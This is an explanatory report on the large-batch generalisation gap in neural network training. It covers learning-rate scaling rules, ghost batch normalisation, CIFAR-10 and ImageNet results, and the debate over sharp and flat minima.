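# The large-batch generalisation gap and whether growing the batch size during training closes it

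## What are batch size and the large-batch generalisation gap?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the network gives good outputs, such as the right label for a photograph or a sensible guess at the next word of a sentence. Before each step, the training program takes a set of examples, works out how the weights should change for each one, and averages the results. The batch size is the number of examples in that set.

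Large batches are attractive because many processors can share the work of each batch. But practitioners noticed long ago that a network trained with large batches often does worse on new data than the same network trained with small ones. They call this shortfall the large-batch generalisation gap. One common response is to start with small batches and increase their size during training. Whether that helps depends on what went wrong in the large-batch run, and the term covers two quite different faults.

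### Loss, gradient and step

The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. An image classifier usually trains on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. If that probability is 90%, the loss on the example is about 0.11, and if it is 10%, the loss is about 2.3. The loss on a data set is the average over its examples.

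The slope for a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight alone increases. The gradient is the list of all the slopes, one per weight. Moving every weight against its slope lowers the loss, provided the move is short enough that the slopes do not change much on the way.

An exact gradient takes a pass over the whole training set, for one move. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* has the arithmetic for ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs. Ninety passes in batches of 256 give 450,000 updates, and the same number of updates with exact gradients would take 5,000 times as much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) therefore estimates the gradient from a random batch. A team at Facebook, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, write the update essentially like this:

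$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \frac{1}{B} \sum_{x \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell(x, w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ updates, $\ell(x, w)$ for the loss on example $x$, $\nabla$ for the gradient and $B$ for the batch size. The learning rate $\eta$, a small positive number, sets how far the weights move. Each update is called a step, and one pass over the training set is an epoch. Most practical versions add momentum, a running accumulation of past gradients that smooths the updates.

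Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its squared gradient. It then moves the weight by $\eta \, m / (\sqrt{v} + \epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old gradients fade from $m$ and $v$. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes a weight with tiny gradients move about as far per step as one with huge gradients.

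The training set supplies the gradients used to train a network, and two other sets are held out of training. The validation set guides choices such as the learning rate, and the test set gives the final score. The loss on either held-out set estimates what *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (Shallue, Lee and colleagues, 2018) calls the out-of-sample loss, the expected loss on a new example from the same source.

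### What a bigger batch buys

Take one weight, and let $G$ be its true slope over all the data. A single random example gives $G$ plus an error, where the errors average out to zero and have variance $\sigma^2$. Now average $B$ independent examples. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum has variance $B\sigma^2$, and dividing the sum by $B$ divides its variance by $B^2$:

$$\text{variance of the batch gradient} = \frac{B\sigma^2}{B^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}$$

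McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, give the same result for all weights at once and note that it is exact only for independent draws. If a batch is drawn without replacement from $D$ examples, the variance is proportional to $1/B - 1/D$. For 512 images out of 50,000, the correction is about 1%, so it rarely matters.

Using eight times as many examples per batch takes eight times the computation and cuts the variance of the gradient estimate by a factor of eight, but the typical error is the square root of the variance, so it falls only by a factor of 2.8. In the analysis in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), many noisy steps on small batches take about the same total computation as a few more accurate steps on large batches. Large batches therefore offer little advantage if total computation is the only concern.

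Large batches can shorten training on parallel hardware. Each training step needs the weights from the previous one, so steps have to run one after another. But the examples within a batch don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can work on many of them at once, and several GPUs can split a batch. Goyal's team cut one ImageNet training run from 29 hours on 8 GPUs to one hour on 256, with no loss of accuracy, by raising the batch size from 256 images to 8,192.

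CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so 200 epochs process 10 million images. That takes 156,250 steps at batch size 64 and about 19,500 at 512. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2026) reports 156,200 and 19,400 steps for these two settings, which matches dropping the incomplete batch at the end of each epoch. On four GPUs, the small-batch run took 338 minutes and the large-batch run took 206. The larger batch cut the number of steps eightfold but the time only 1.6-fold, because each step took about five times as long.

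Once a batch is so big that two random batches give nearly the same gradient, doubling it again helps very little. The critical batch size is the size at which the benefit of a larger batch starts to shrink. If the batch size changes during a run, its average is the total number of examples processed divided by the number of steps, and a fair comparison with a constant batch size has to use the same average.

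### Scaling the learning rate

If the run at batch 512 keeps the learning rate that suited batch 64, it takes an eighth as many steps of about the same length, so the weights do not move nearly as far. The steps therefore have to be longer, and how much longer depends on the optimiser.

The linear rule for SGD is to multiply the learning rate by $k$ when the batch size is multiplied by $k$. Goyal and colleagues compare $k$ small steps with one big step over the same examples. The small steps move the weights by $\eta$ times the sum of $k$ batch gradients. The big step moves them by the new learning rate times the average of $k$ batch gradients, all taken at the starting point. If the gradient barely changes over the $k$ small steps, the two moves are about equal when the new rate is $k\eta$. Their variances are also equal, since the small steps have a total variance of $k \cdot \eta^2 \sigma^2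 / B$ and the big step has a variance of $(k\eta)^2 \cdot \sigma^2 / (kB)$. In the CIFAR-10 example, the rule raises the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.4.

That condition is least likely to hold at the start of training, when the gradient changes fast. Goyal's team therefore had to raise the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, a technique called warm-up. Even with warm-up, accuracy on ImageNet fell quickly beyond roughly 8,000 images per batch.

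For Adam, when the batch size is multiplied by $k$, the learning rate should be multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (Malladi, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) derives this rule in general, but the reasoning is visible in its warm-up case. There, the true gradient is a constant $G$, and the noise in each batch gradient has a standard deviation $s$ much larger than $G$. Then $\sqrt{v}$ settles near $s$, and each step is roughly $\eta/s$ times the batch gradient. After $n$ steps the weights have drifted by $n\eta G/s$, with a random scatter of variance $n\eta^2$.

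If the batch is 16 times larger and training takes a sixteenth as many steps, each step must move 16 times as far to cover the same distance. The noise $s$ falls by a factor of 4, since it scales as $1/\sqrt{B}$. Dividing by this smaller $s$ makes the useful part of each step 4 times longer, so the learning rate needs to rise only 4 times. Both the drift and the scatter are then the same as before. Fazla's team followed this rule when they increased a small language model's batch size from 32 text sequences to 512 and raised the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.016.

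Malladi's full rule also multiplies Adam's $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$ by $k$ and divides $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt{k}$. Taken literally, the rule lowers $\beta_1$ from the common value of 0.9 to 0 after a tenfold increase in batch size, so it can't be applied to larger increases. The derivation also assumes that gradient noise is much larger than the true gradient, which is no longer true when the batch is large enough.

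There is also a square-root rule for SGD, which causes some confusion. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) wanted one large-batch step to be as random as one small-batch step. The variance of a single step scales as $\eta^2/B$, so they scaled the learning rate with $\sqrt{B}$. That is reasonable if both runs take the same number of steps, as theirs did. For runs that process the same amount of data, the linear rule matches the randomness over the whole run.

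Both rules are only good first guesses. For its language-model runs, *ScheduleFree+* (2026) tuned the learning rate at 1 million tokens per batch (a token is a word or a piece of one) and used the square-root rule to set it for every other batch size. Adam with weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, performed sharply worse at 4 million. Shallue and colleagues tuned every batch size separately across many tasks and found that the best learning rates did not consistently follow any simple formula. A poor large-batch result may therefore be due only to a poor choice of learning rate.

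### Two gaps under one name

The older meaning of "generalisation gap" comes from image classification. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained networks until the loss stopped improving, once with batches of 256 and once with a tenth of the training set in each batch. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, their deeper network classified 99.1% of training images and 63.1% of test images correctly after small-batch training, compared with 99.6% and 57.8% after large-batch training. The large-batch network fitted the training data at least as well but did worse on the test images, so the train-test gap, the difference between accuracy on training data and on unseen data, grew from 36 to 42 percentage points.

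A gap like that needs multi-epoch training, in which the network trains on the same images repeatedly until it has nearly memorised them. Most language models instead have single-pass pre-training, in which they see each piece of text about once. Each new batch is text the network has not seen before, so the training loss on it estimates the loss on unseen data, and there is almost no train-test gap.

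Large batches can still do worse when training language models. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 30 million weights on 600 million tokens, in sequences of 512 tokens, at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences. They tuned four optimisers separately at each size, and all four did best at the smallest batch and got worse as the batch grew. The step counts largely explain this. Batch size 1 allows about 1.2 million steps on that much text, while batch size 4,096 allows only 286, so the weights don't move far enough and both training loss and validation loss are worse. This report uses "loss gap at equal data" to mean the extra validation loss of a large-batch run over a small-batch run that processed the same number of tokens.

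If a large-batch run reaches as good a training loss as a small-batch run but a worse test result, the problem is the gap between training and test performance. If its training loss is also worse, the run has made too little progress, which can happen in multi-epoch training too. Goyal's team concluded that on ImageNet large batches mainly made the loss harder to reduce, and that the networks generalised well once warm-up had dealt with this.

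Shallue and colleagues sorted earlier experiments by whether training stopped at convergence, after a fixed number of steps, or after a fixed number of epochs. A larger batch takes fewer steps in a fixed number of epochs and processes more data in a fixed number of steps. The same two batch sizes can show a gap under one of these budgets and none under another, which explains much of the disagreement in the literature.

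A remedy for one gap need not help the other. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Fazla and colleagues, the final training loss was 0.00026 at batch 64 and 0.00020 at batch 512, and yet the small batch had the lower test loss. A method that drives the training loss down further has nothing to offer a run like that. Going the other way, people often credit the noise in small-batch gradients with steering a network towards solutions that hold up on new images. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, looked for the same benefit in single-pass training, on images and on text, and did not find it. At an equal number of steps the larger batch was consistently ahead, which leaves small batches with one advantage, that their steps are cheaper. (The separation is not perfectly clean. Weight decay, which many people think of as protection against memorising, improved some of their single-pass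 runs too.)

Hoffer and colleagues closed the gap on images by training the large-batch network for more epochs, until it had taken as many steps as the small-batch one. In the CIFAR-10 example, that means training at batch 512 for 1,600 epochs instead of 200, which takes eight times the computation. In single-pass training, matching the small-batch step count would require eight times as much text.

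## How large is the gap on CIFAR-10, and does tuning remove it?

In the best-known measurement of the gap, switching from small to large batches lowered the test accuracy of two CIFAR-10 classifiers by two to three percentage points. Later studies using other training recipes on CIFAR-10 have found losses ranging from zero to more than eight points. Most of that variation comes from how many steps the large-batch run took and how carefully its learning rate was tuned, but a smaller part seems to remain after accounting for both.

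### The original measurement

Keskar and colleagues trained six networks on four data sets. Two were plain stacks of fully connected layers, one for handwritten digits (the MNIST set) and one for speech recordings (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. A shallow one and a deep one each learned CIFAR-10 and then, in separate runs, CIFAR-100. The large batch, a tenth of the training set, came to 5,000 images for the CIFAR sets, so an epoch of CIFAR-10 took 10 steps, against about 195 at the small batch of 256. All runs used Adam. These are the averages over five random starting points, in per cent:

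| Network and data | Training, small batch | Training, large batch | Test, small batch | Test, large batch | Test accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 99.66 | 99.92 | 98.03 | 97.81 | 0.22 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 99.99 | 98.35 | 64.02 | 59.45 | 4.57 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.89 | 99.66 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 2.78 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 99.99 | 99.99 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 1.98 |
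| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.56 | 99.88 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 3.13 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 99.10 | 99.57 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 5.27 |

The deep CIFAR-10 network shows the gap most clearly. Small-batch and large-batch training both reached 99.99% accuracy on the training images, but large-batch training led to about 200 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images. With the shallow network, it led to about 280 more. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of at most 0.42 percentage points across the five runs, so random variation between runs does not explain the gap.

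Ordinary overfitting does not explain the gap either. When a network overfits, its test accuracy peaks and then declines as the network memorises quirks of the training set. Keskar's team saw no such decline, so stopping the large-batch runs earlier would not have helped. They attributed the gap to the sharp minima that large batches tend to find, an explanation covered in the next section.

Shallue and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in the experiment. Keskar's team used the same learning rate for both batch sizes, whereas the square-root rule for Adam would have raised it more than fourfold for the large batch. The networks also contained batch normalisation layers, whose behaviour depends on the batch size, and these probably normalised over the whole large batch.

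The third complication is in Keskar's appendix, where the team repeated the image experiments with data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the pictures (mirror images, rotations of up to 10 degrees and shifts of up to a fifth of the picture's size). The shallow CIFAR-10 network then scored 83.63% with small batches and 82.50% with large ones. The deep network scored 89.82% and 90.26%, which is a tie because the large-batch runs varied by more than a point. The two-to-three-point gap therefore applies to networks trained without augmentation and at an untuned learning rate.

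### Giving the large batch as many steps

Hoffer and colleagues used SGD with momentum to compare batches of 128 and 4,096, which give about 390 and 12 steps per epoch on CIFAR-10. They first trained with both sizes for the same number of epochs at the same learning rate, then improved the large-batch run with three cumulative changes.

They first multiplied the learning rate by the square root of 32, or about 5.7. To keep training from diverging in the first few steps, they clipped the gradients, which means shortening any gradient that is too long.

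The second change concerned batch normalisation. A layer of this kind rescales the network's internal signals. For each signal it computes the mean and standard deviation over the images in the batch, subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale and a shift that the network learns. The output for one photograph therefore depends on which other photographs share its batch. In a batch of 128, the mean wobbles from one batch to the next by about 9% of the signal's standard deviation. In a batch of 4,096 the wobble is under 2%. So a change of batch size also changes the function that training optimises, quite apart from the gradient noise. Ghost batch normalisation undoes this change in four steps:

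1. Split the 4,096 images into 32 "ghost" batches of 128.
2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of each signal within each ghost batch, and normalise its 128 images with those figures alone.
3. Average the gradients from all 4,096 images and update the weights once.
4. Feed the 32 sets of means and standard deviations one by one into a running average, and normalise test images with that average.

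Step 2 restores the noise of a small batch, while step 3 keeps the accurate gradient of a large one. The method requires no extra updates. Training on many GPUs often does the same by accident, because each GPU normalises only its own share of the batch.

Finally, Hoffer's team trained for longer. They had noticed that the weights' distance from their starting point grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, whatever the batch size, so a run with 1/32 of the steps doesn't get as far. They therefore stretched every phase of the training schedule by a factor of 32 to match the small batch's number of steps. Much of the benefit came from the long first phase at a high learning rate, even after the validation error had stopped changing, but the improvement only showed once the learning rate dropped.

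These are the CIFAR-10 results, as validation accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Batch 128 | Batch 4,096, unchanged recipe | Higher learning rate | Plus ghost batch normalisation | Plus equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keskar's shallow network | 87.80 | 83.95 | 86.15 | 86.40 | 88.20 |
| ResNet-44 | 92.83 | 86.10 | 89.30 | 90.50 | 93.07 |
| VGG | 92.30 | 84.10 | 88.60 | 91.50 | 93.03 |

With an unchanged training recipe, the gap is between 4 and 8 percentage points, larger than Keskar's. Raising the learning rate removes about half of the gap or slightly more. With ghost batch normalisation added, the three networks still trail their small-batch runs by 1.4, 2.3 and 0.8 points. Training for the same number of steps as the small-batch runs brings all three slightly above them. On CIFAR-100, a wider network finished at 73.57%, compared with 73.70% for its small-batch run.

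The training recipe affected the score more than the batch size did. In the first row, Hoffer's version of Keskar's shallow network scored 83.95% in its worst large-batch run, nearly four points above what Keskar's team originally got from the same design with small batches and no augmentation.

Training for the same number of steps favours the large batch, though. At 4,096 images per step, the longer run processed 32 times as much data as the small-batch run it caught up with, and Hoffer's team did not give the small batch any extra epochs.

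### Holding the number of epochs fixed

Someone who wants a faster run, and not a costlier one, has to keep the number of epochs the same. Goyal and colleagues did that on ImageNet, with a network called ResNet-50, 90 epochs for every batch size, and tenfold cuts in the learning rate after epochs 30, 60 and 80. They normalised in groups of 32 images throughout, which amounts to ghost batch normalisation. At batch 8,192 that leaves only about 14,000 steps. This is what became of the validation error under different treatments of the learning rate, averaged over five runs:

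| Batch size | Learning rate | Start of training | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | Full rate at once | 23.60 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Gradual rise over five epochs | 23.74 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Full rate at once | 24.84 |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | Five epochs at 0.1, then a jump | 25.88 |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | Gradual rise over five epochs | 26.22 |
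| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | Full rate at once | 41.67 |

At the same batch size, the gap can be 18 points or 0.14 points, depending on the learning rate and how the first five epochs are run. The square-root rule worked well for Hoffer's team when large and small batches trained for the same number of steps, but it does badly here, as expected when the number of epochs is fixed.

When Goyal's large batches did worse than the baseline on validation data, they also did worse on the training data. Without warm-up, validation error was about 1.2 points higher than the baseline's, and training error was about 2.1 points higher. At batch sizes of 16,384 images and above, where even warm-up no longer helps, the training curves lag behind the baseline throughout.

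Large batches do more harm on CIFAR-10 because its training set is so small that they leave very few steps. The most careful measurement at a fixed number of epochs is in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Smith, Elsen and De (2020) trained a Wide-ResNet, a network with shortcut connections and extra-wide layers, for 200 epochs at every batch size, using ghost batch normalisation and searching for the best learning rate each time. With plain SGD, test accuracy stayed level up to a batch of 512 and fell beyond that. Momentum helped only above about 512. The final training loss followed almost the same pattern, so much of the damage at a fixed number of epochs is again a lack of training progress, and tuning the learning rate doesn't remove it.

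### Tuning every batch size separately

Tuning the learning rate at batch 128 and using a scaling rule to set it for other batch sizes favours batch 128 and its neighbours in the comparison. Shallue and colleagues avoided this by tuning separately at each batch size. In most of their experiments they sampled 100 combinations of learning rate, momentum and, where the network needed it, a schedule for lowering the learning rate. If the best combination sat at the edge of the range, they moved the range and searched again. They trained 168,160 models across 35 combinations of network, data set and optimiser, and counted the steps each batch size needed to reach a chosen validation error.

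Larger batches never needed more training steps. At first, each doubling of the batch size halved the number of steps, then the savings shrank and finally vanished. The batch size at which the halving stops depends heavily on the optimiser. With the small network ResNet-8 on CIFAR-10, it was 16 for plain SGD and 256 for Nesterov momentum.

This explains a well-known result in favour of small batches. In *Revisiting Small Batch Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Masters and Luschi (2018) trained the same ResNet-8 for a fixed number of epochs and found that its CIFAR-10 accuracy declined above a batch size of 16. But they used plain SGD, which needs proportionally fewer steps as the batch grows only up to a batch size of 16. With momentum, the decline should start at a much larger batch size. On ImageNet, Masters and Luschi got their best accuracy with batches of 16 to 64, while Goyal's team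 saw no decline between 64 and 8,192, so their ImageNet result also seems to depend on the training recipe.

Shallue's team also compared the best error that each batch size could reach under two kinds of budget. Larger batches reached lower error when the number of steps was limited, and smaller batches did when the number of epochs was limited. On MNIST and Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format), two of the easiest data sets in the field, the team also used budgets big enough to bring the error close to its floor. The differences between batch sizes were then too small to tell from noise, but getting there took millions of steps for small batches and thousands of epochs for large ones.

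From this they concluded that they had found "no evidence that larger batch sizes degrade out-of-sample performance". Their evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker than that sentence suggests, because they measured only the steps needed to reach targets they had chosen as reliably reachable. Two batch sizes can both reach a target even if one would go on to a clearly better result. They also counted a batch size as successful if just one of its 100 trials reached the target.

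On ImageNet, they did find something like a gap. With batch sizes above 16,384, ResNet-50 could not reach 25% validation error until they added label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing lowered the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and had no visible effect at small ones. They confirmed that the improvement came from reduced overfitting. Penalising large weights more heavily and adding random noise to the gradients had not helped. So tuning the learning rate was not always enough, and large batches needed a form of regularisation (any measure that discourages a network from memorising) that small batches did not.

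Measurements from 2026 look much worse for large batches. *Tula* (Tyagi and Wang, 2026) describes a system that picks a batch size for a given cluster of machines, and motivates it with test accuracies at a range of batch sizes. AlexNet, an older image network, fell from 82% to 37% as the batch grew from 128 to 2,048. MobileNetv3, a network designed for phones, fell from 80% to 20% between 256 and 8,192. Tyagi and Wang attribute the decline to the generalisation gap.

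They did not retune the learning rate for these runs. Each network had one initial rate, 0.05 for ResNet-50 and 0.01 for the others, and they report no search at the larger batch sizes. The last row of Goyal's table has the same problem, and there accuracy fell by 18 points just because the learning rate was left unchanged. Small data sets make the problem worse. AlexNet was trained on Caltech-101, which has about 9,000 images, so a batch of 2,048 allows four or five steps per epoch. The first cut in the learning rate came after 25 epochs, when the run had taken roughly 110 steps, against about 1,750 at batch 128. After 110 small steps a network has hardly started to learn, so its low test accuracy is very weak evidence of how it generalises.

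One of Tyagi and Wang's comparison methods adjusts the learning rate by the linear rule, from a base batch size of 128 and with five epochs of warm-up. It raised AlexNet's accuracy at batch 256 from 80.62% to 83.38%, but reduced VGG11's accuracy at batch 1,024 from 83.30% to 7.50%. A search at each batch size would have rejected the VGG11 setting. Another method, LARS, sets a separate learning rate for each layer. With LARS, ResNet-50's accuracy rose as the batch grew, from 83.26% at 1,024 to 86.77% at 4,096.

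Tyagi and Wang's ResNet-50 results can also be compared with outside figures. Using linear scaling and warm-up at batch 4,096, they report 70.11% on ImageNet. Their description of the set-up says this is top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Goyal's team got 76.26% at twice that batch size on the stricter top-1 measure, which allows one guess, so something other than batch size was holding the 2026 runs back. Those runs are good evidence of what happens when the batch size is raised and the rest of the recipe is left alone, but they don't reliably show how large a gap tuning can't remove.

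### What remains after equal steps and tuning

The strongest evidence for a gap that remains after both remedies is a second experiment by Smith and colleagues. They trained the same Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 9,725 steps at every batch size, again using ghost batch normalisation and searching for the best learning rate each time. Test accuracy was 94.9% at a batch size of 2,048 and 92.5% at 16,384. The larger batch made nearly 50% more errors even though it trained for about 3,200 epochs, compared with 400 for the smaller one. Larger batches could even reach a lower training loss in these equal-step experiments, so a failure to reduce the training loss does not explain the gap.

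This doesn't contradict Hoffer's result. Hoffer's largest CIFAR-10 batch was 4,096, and Shallue's team had noted that an effect might appear at still larger sizes. It doesn't quite contradict Shallue's conclusion either, since Shallue's team allowed that large batches might need additional regularisation, and Smith's team tuned the learning rate but not the regularisation.

Later work changed the regularisation too. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in every batch. It reached 95.68% accuracy, about the same as a strong small-batch baseline, but needed more steps than usual, aggressive gradient clipping and extra penalty terms in the loss. That result relied on random augmentation, which reintroduces some randomness into training, so they also trained a version with no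 randomness in its gradients, and it still passed 95%. They don't claim the method is efficient.

*Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD* (2022) isolates one such penalty. In one of its CIFAR-10 experiments, a VGG11 network scored 78.19% with small batches and 73.90% with large ones. The network had no batch normalisation layers, so they cannot be the source of this gap. Adding a penalty on the size of the gradient, measured on small slices of the large batch, raised the large-batch score to 77.62%. A related penalty, on a quantity called the Fisher trace, raised it to 79.10%.

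On CIFAR-10, with equal steps and a tuned learning rate, a train-test gap of about two and a half points remains at a batch size of a third of the training set. It has not appeared at batch sizes of 4,096 or below, and regularisation can probably remove it. The gap is harder to remove at a fixed number of epochs. Even with a higher learning rate and ghost batch normalisation, Hoffer's networks at 4,096 stayed 0.8 to 2.3 points behind, and Smith's network still lost accuracy beyond 512 despite a separate search at each batch size. Schedules that grow the batch usually aim to save time within a fixed number of epochs, as in the 2026 CIFAR-10 runs by Fazla and colleagues, so the fixed-epoch gap is the one they need to close.

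## Why might small batches generalise better?

A shortage of steps accounts for much of the CIFAR-10 gap, as Hoffer's longer runs showed. But it doesn't explain why a large-batch network can fit the training images at least as well as a small-batch one and still do worse on new images. Most explanations of this take one of two forms. One is that large batches lead to narrow valleys in the loss and small batches to wide ones. The other is that the randomness in small-batch gradients acts as a regulariser. Many researchers believe both, since the randomness could push the weights out of narrow valleys. But the two ideas lead to different predictions, and a few experiments can distinguish between them.

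### Narrow and wide minima

A minimum is a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers the loss. It is sharp if the loss climbs steeply nearby and flat if it climbs slowly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima should generalise better, because weights that tolerate small errors can be written with fewer digits, and simpler descriptions tend to hold up on new data. Keskar and colleagues illustrated the idea with a sketch in which the training and test losses, computed on different examples, have slightly different lowest points. This shift raises the test loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

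Suppose a model has a single weight $w$ and a training loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$, where the curvature $h$ is 1 in a wide valley and 100 in a narrow one. Training brings the weight to $w = 0$, where the training loss is zero in both valleys. If the test loss is the same curve shifted sideways by 0.1, then the test loss at $w = 0$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}h(0.1)^2$. This is 0.005 in the wide valley and 0.5 in the narrow one, a hundred times as high.

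To measure sharpness in a real network, Keskar's team looked for the worst small change to the weights:

$$\phi = 100 \times \frac{\max_z L(w+z) - L(w)}{1 + L(w)}, \qquad |z_i| \le \epsilon\,(|w_i| + 1)$$

Here $L$ is the training loss, $z$ is the change, and $\epsilon$ limits how far each weight $w_i$ may move. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the wide valley in the example scores 0.5 and the narrow one 50. The real measurements used $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a short search for the $z$ that raised the loss most. The shallow CIFAR-10 network scored 29 after small-batch training and 707 after large-batch training, and the deep one scored 9 and 925. Since the training loss was near zero, a score of 925 means that moving each weight by roughly 0.001 could raise the loss by about 9. All six networks scored higher after large-batch training. The large-batch minima were steep in only a few directions, about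 5% of the space, and fairly flat in the rest.

*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It compares networks by the top eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature $h$ in the direction where the loss curves most. The eigenvalue was 0.19 for a small-batch network with 85.78% test accuracy and 2.24 for a large-batch one with 84.17%. Small random changes to the weights raised the loss by 158% in the small-batch network and by 1,932% in the large-batch one.

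Keskar's team also tested switching from small to large batches during training. They trained with batches of 256 for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and started a large-batch run from each saved copy. Runs started from the first few copies were as sharp and as inaccurate as runs that used large batches from the start. Runs started from later copies reached flatter minima and better test accuracy. This suggests that small batches find a good region early on and that large batches can then complete the training.

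This evidence shows that sharpness and poor test accuracy often occur together, but some of the same team's results count against any stronger claim. When they trained on randomly altered images, the deep CIFAR-10 network did as well on test data with large batches as with small ones, yet its large-batch minimum still had a sharpness of 469.

### Rescaling the weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. They argued that the same network can be sharp or flat depending on how one writes down its weights. Their argument uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. So in a ReLU network with two layers of weights, multiplying the first layer by $\alpha$ and dividing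 the second by $\alpha$ leaves the outputs unchanged.

The smallest such network has one weight in each layer and computes $\max(0, w_1 x)\, w_2$. Train it on one example with input 1 and target 1, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. Every positive pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ is a minimum, and all these pairs give identical outputs on every input. The Hessian at such a minimum is

$$\begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1 w_2 \\ w_1 w_2 & w_1^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

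and its top eigenvalue is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$. At $(1, 1)$ that is 2. At $(10, 0.1)$ it is about 100. The curvature has risen fiftyfold, and the two networks must generalise equally well because they are the same function. Dinh and colleagues prove the general version. Any minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian has an exact twin whose top curvature is as large as one likes.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) reply in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization* that SGD would probably never reach the rescaled copies, so sharpness might still be a useful predictor of generalisation among the minima that training does reach.

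The other reply is to fix the measure. *ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines adaptive sharpness, in which the allowed change to each weight is proportional to the weight's size. In the example, if each weight can change by up to a fraction $\rho$ of its size, the worst case multiplies both weights by $1 + \rho$ and raises the loss to $\tfrac{1}{2}((1+\rho)^2 - 1)^2$ at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$. Keskar's measure would also be equal at the two points if its limit did not include the "+1". With the "+1" and $\epsilon = 0.001$, it is about nine times higher at $(10, 0.1)$ than at $(1, 1)$.

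On small image data sets, adaptive sharpness, which corrects for rescaling, tracked the train-test gap better than plain sharpness did. Kwon's team trained networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), and ranked them by sharpness and by train-test gap. They measured the agreement between the two rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair of networks, 0 if they agree no better than chance and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.174 for plain sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Among networks that differed only in batch size, it was 0.667 for plain sharpness and 0.696 for adaptive sharpness. So rescaling was a problem mostly when comparing networks that differed in other settings, especially weight decay.

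### Sharpness as a predictor

Larger studies have found a much weaker link between sharpness and generalisation. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness, to which the rescaling objection does not apply. It used 56 vision transformers (image networks with the same basic design as language models) that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, depending on the version of the measure. Among 50 language models trained on one sentence-comparison task with different random seeds, the correlation never exceeded 0.04.

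They then returned to CIFAR-10 and trained 200 ResNet-18 networks to at most 1% training error. Sharpness predicted test error well among networks trained with the same image augmentations, but across all 200 its correlation with test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. Sharpness was correlated with the learning rate, whether or not a higher learning rate improved generalisation.

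A toy model shows why no single measure of sharpness is likely to predict test error everywhere. In a diagonal linear network, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient is the product of two trainable weights. Andriushchenko et al. show that, with suitable scaling, the average rise in loss under random changes to the weights equals the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case rise equals the largest absolute coefficient. A small sum is a good sign if few inputs matter, and a small maximum is a better sign if nearly all do, so which measure predicts test error depends on the data.

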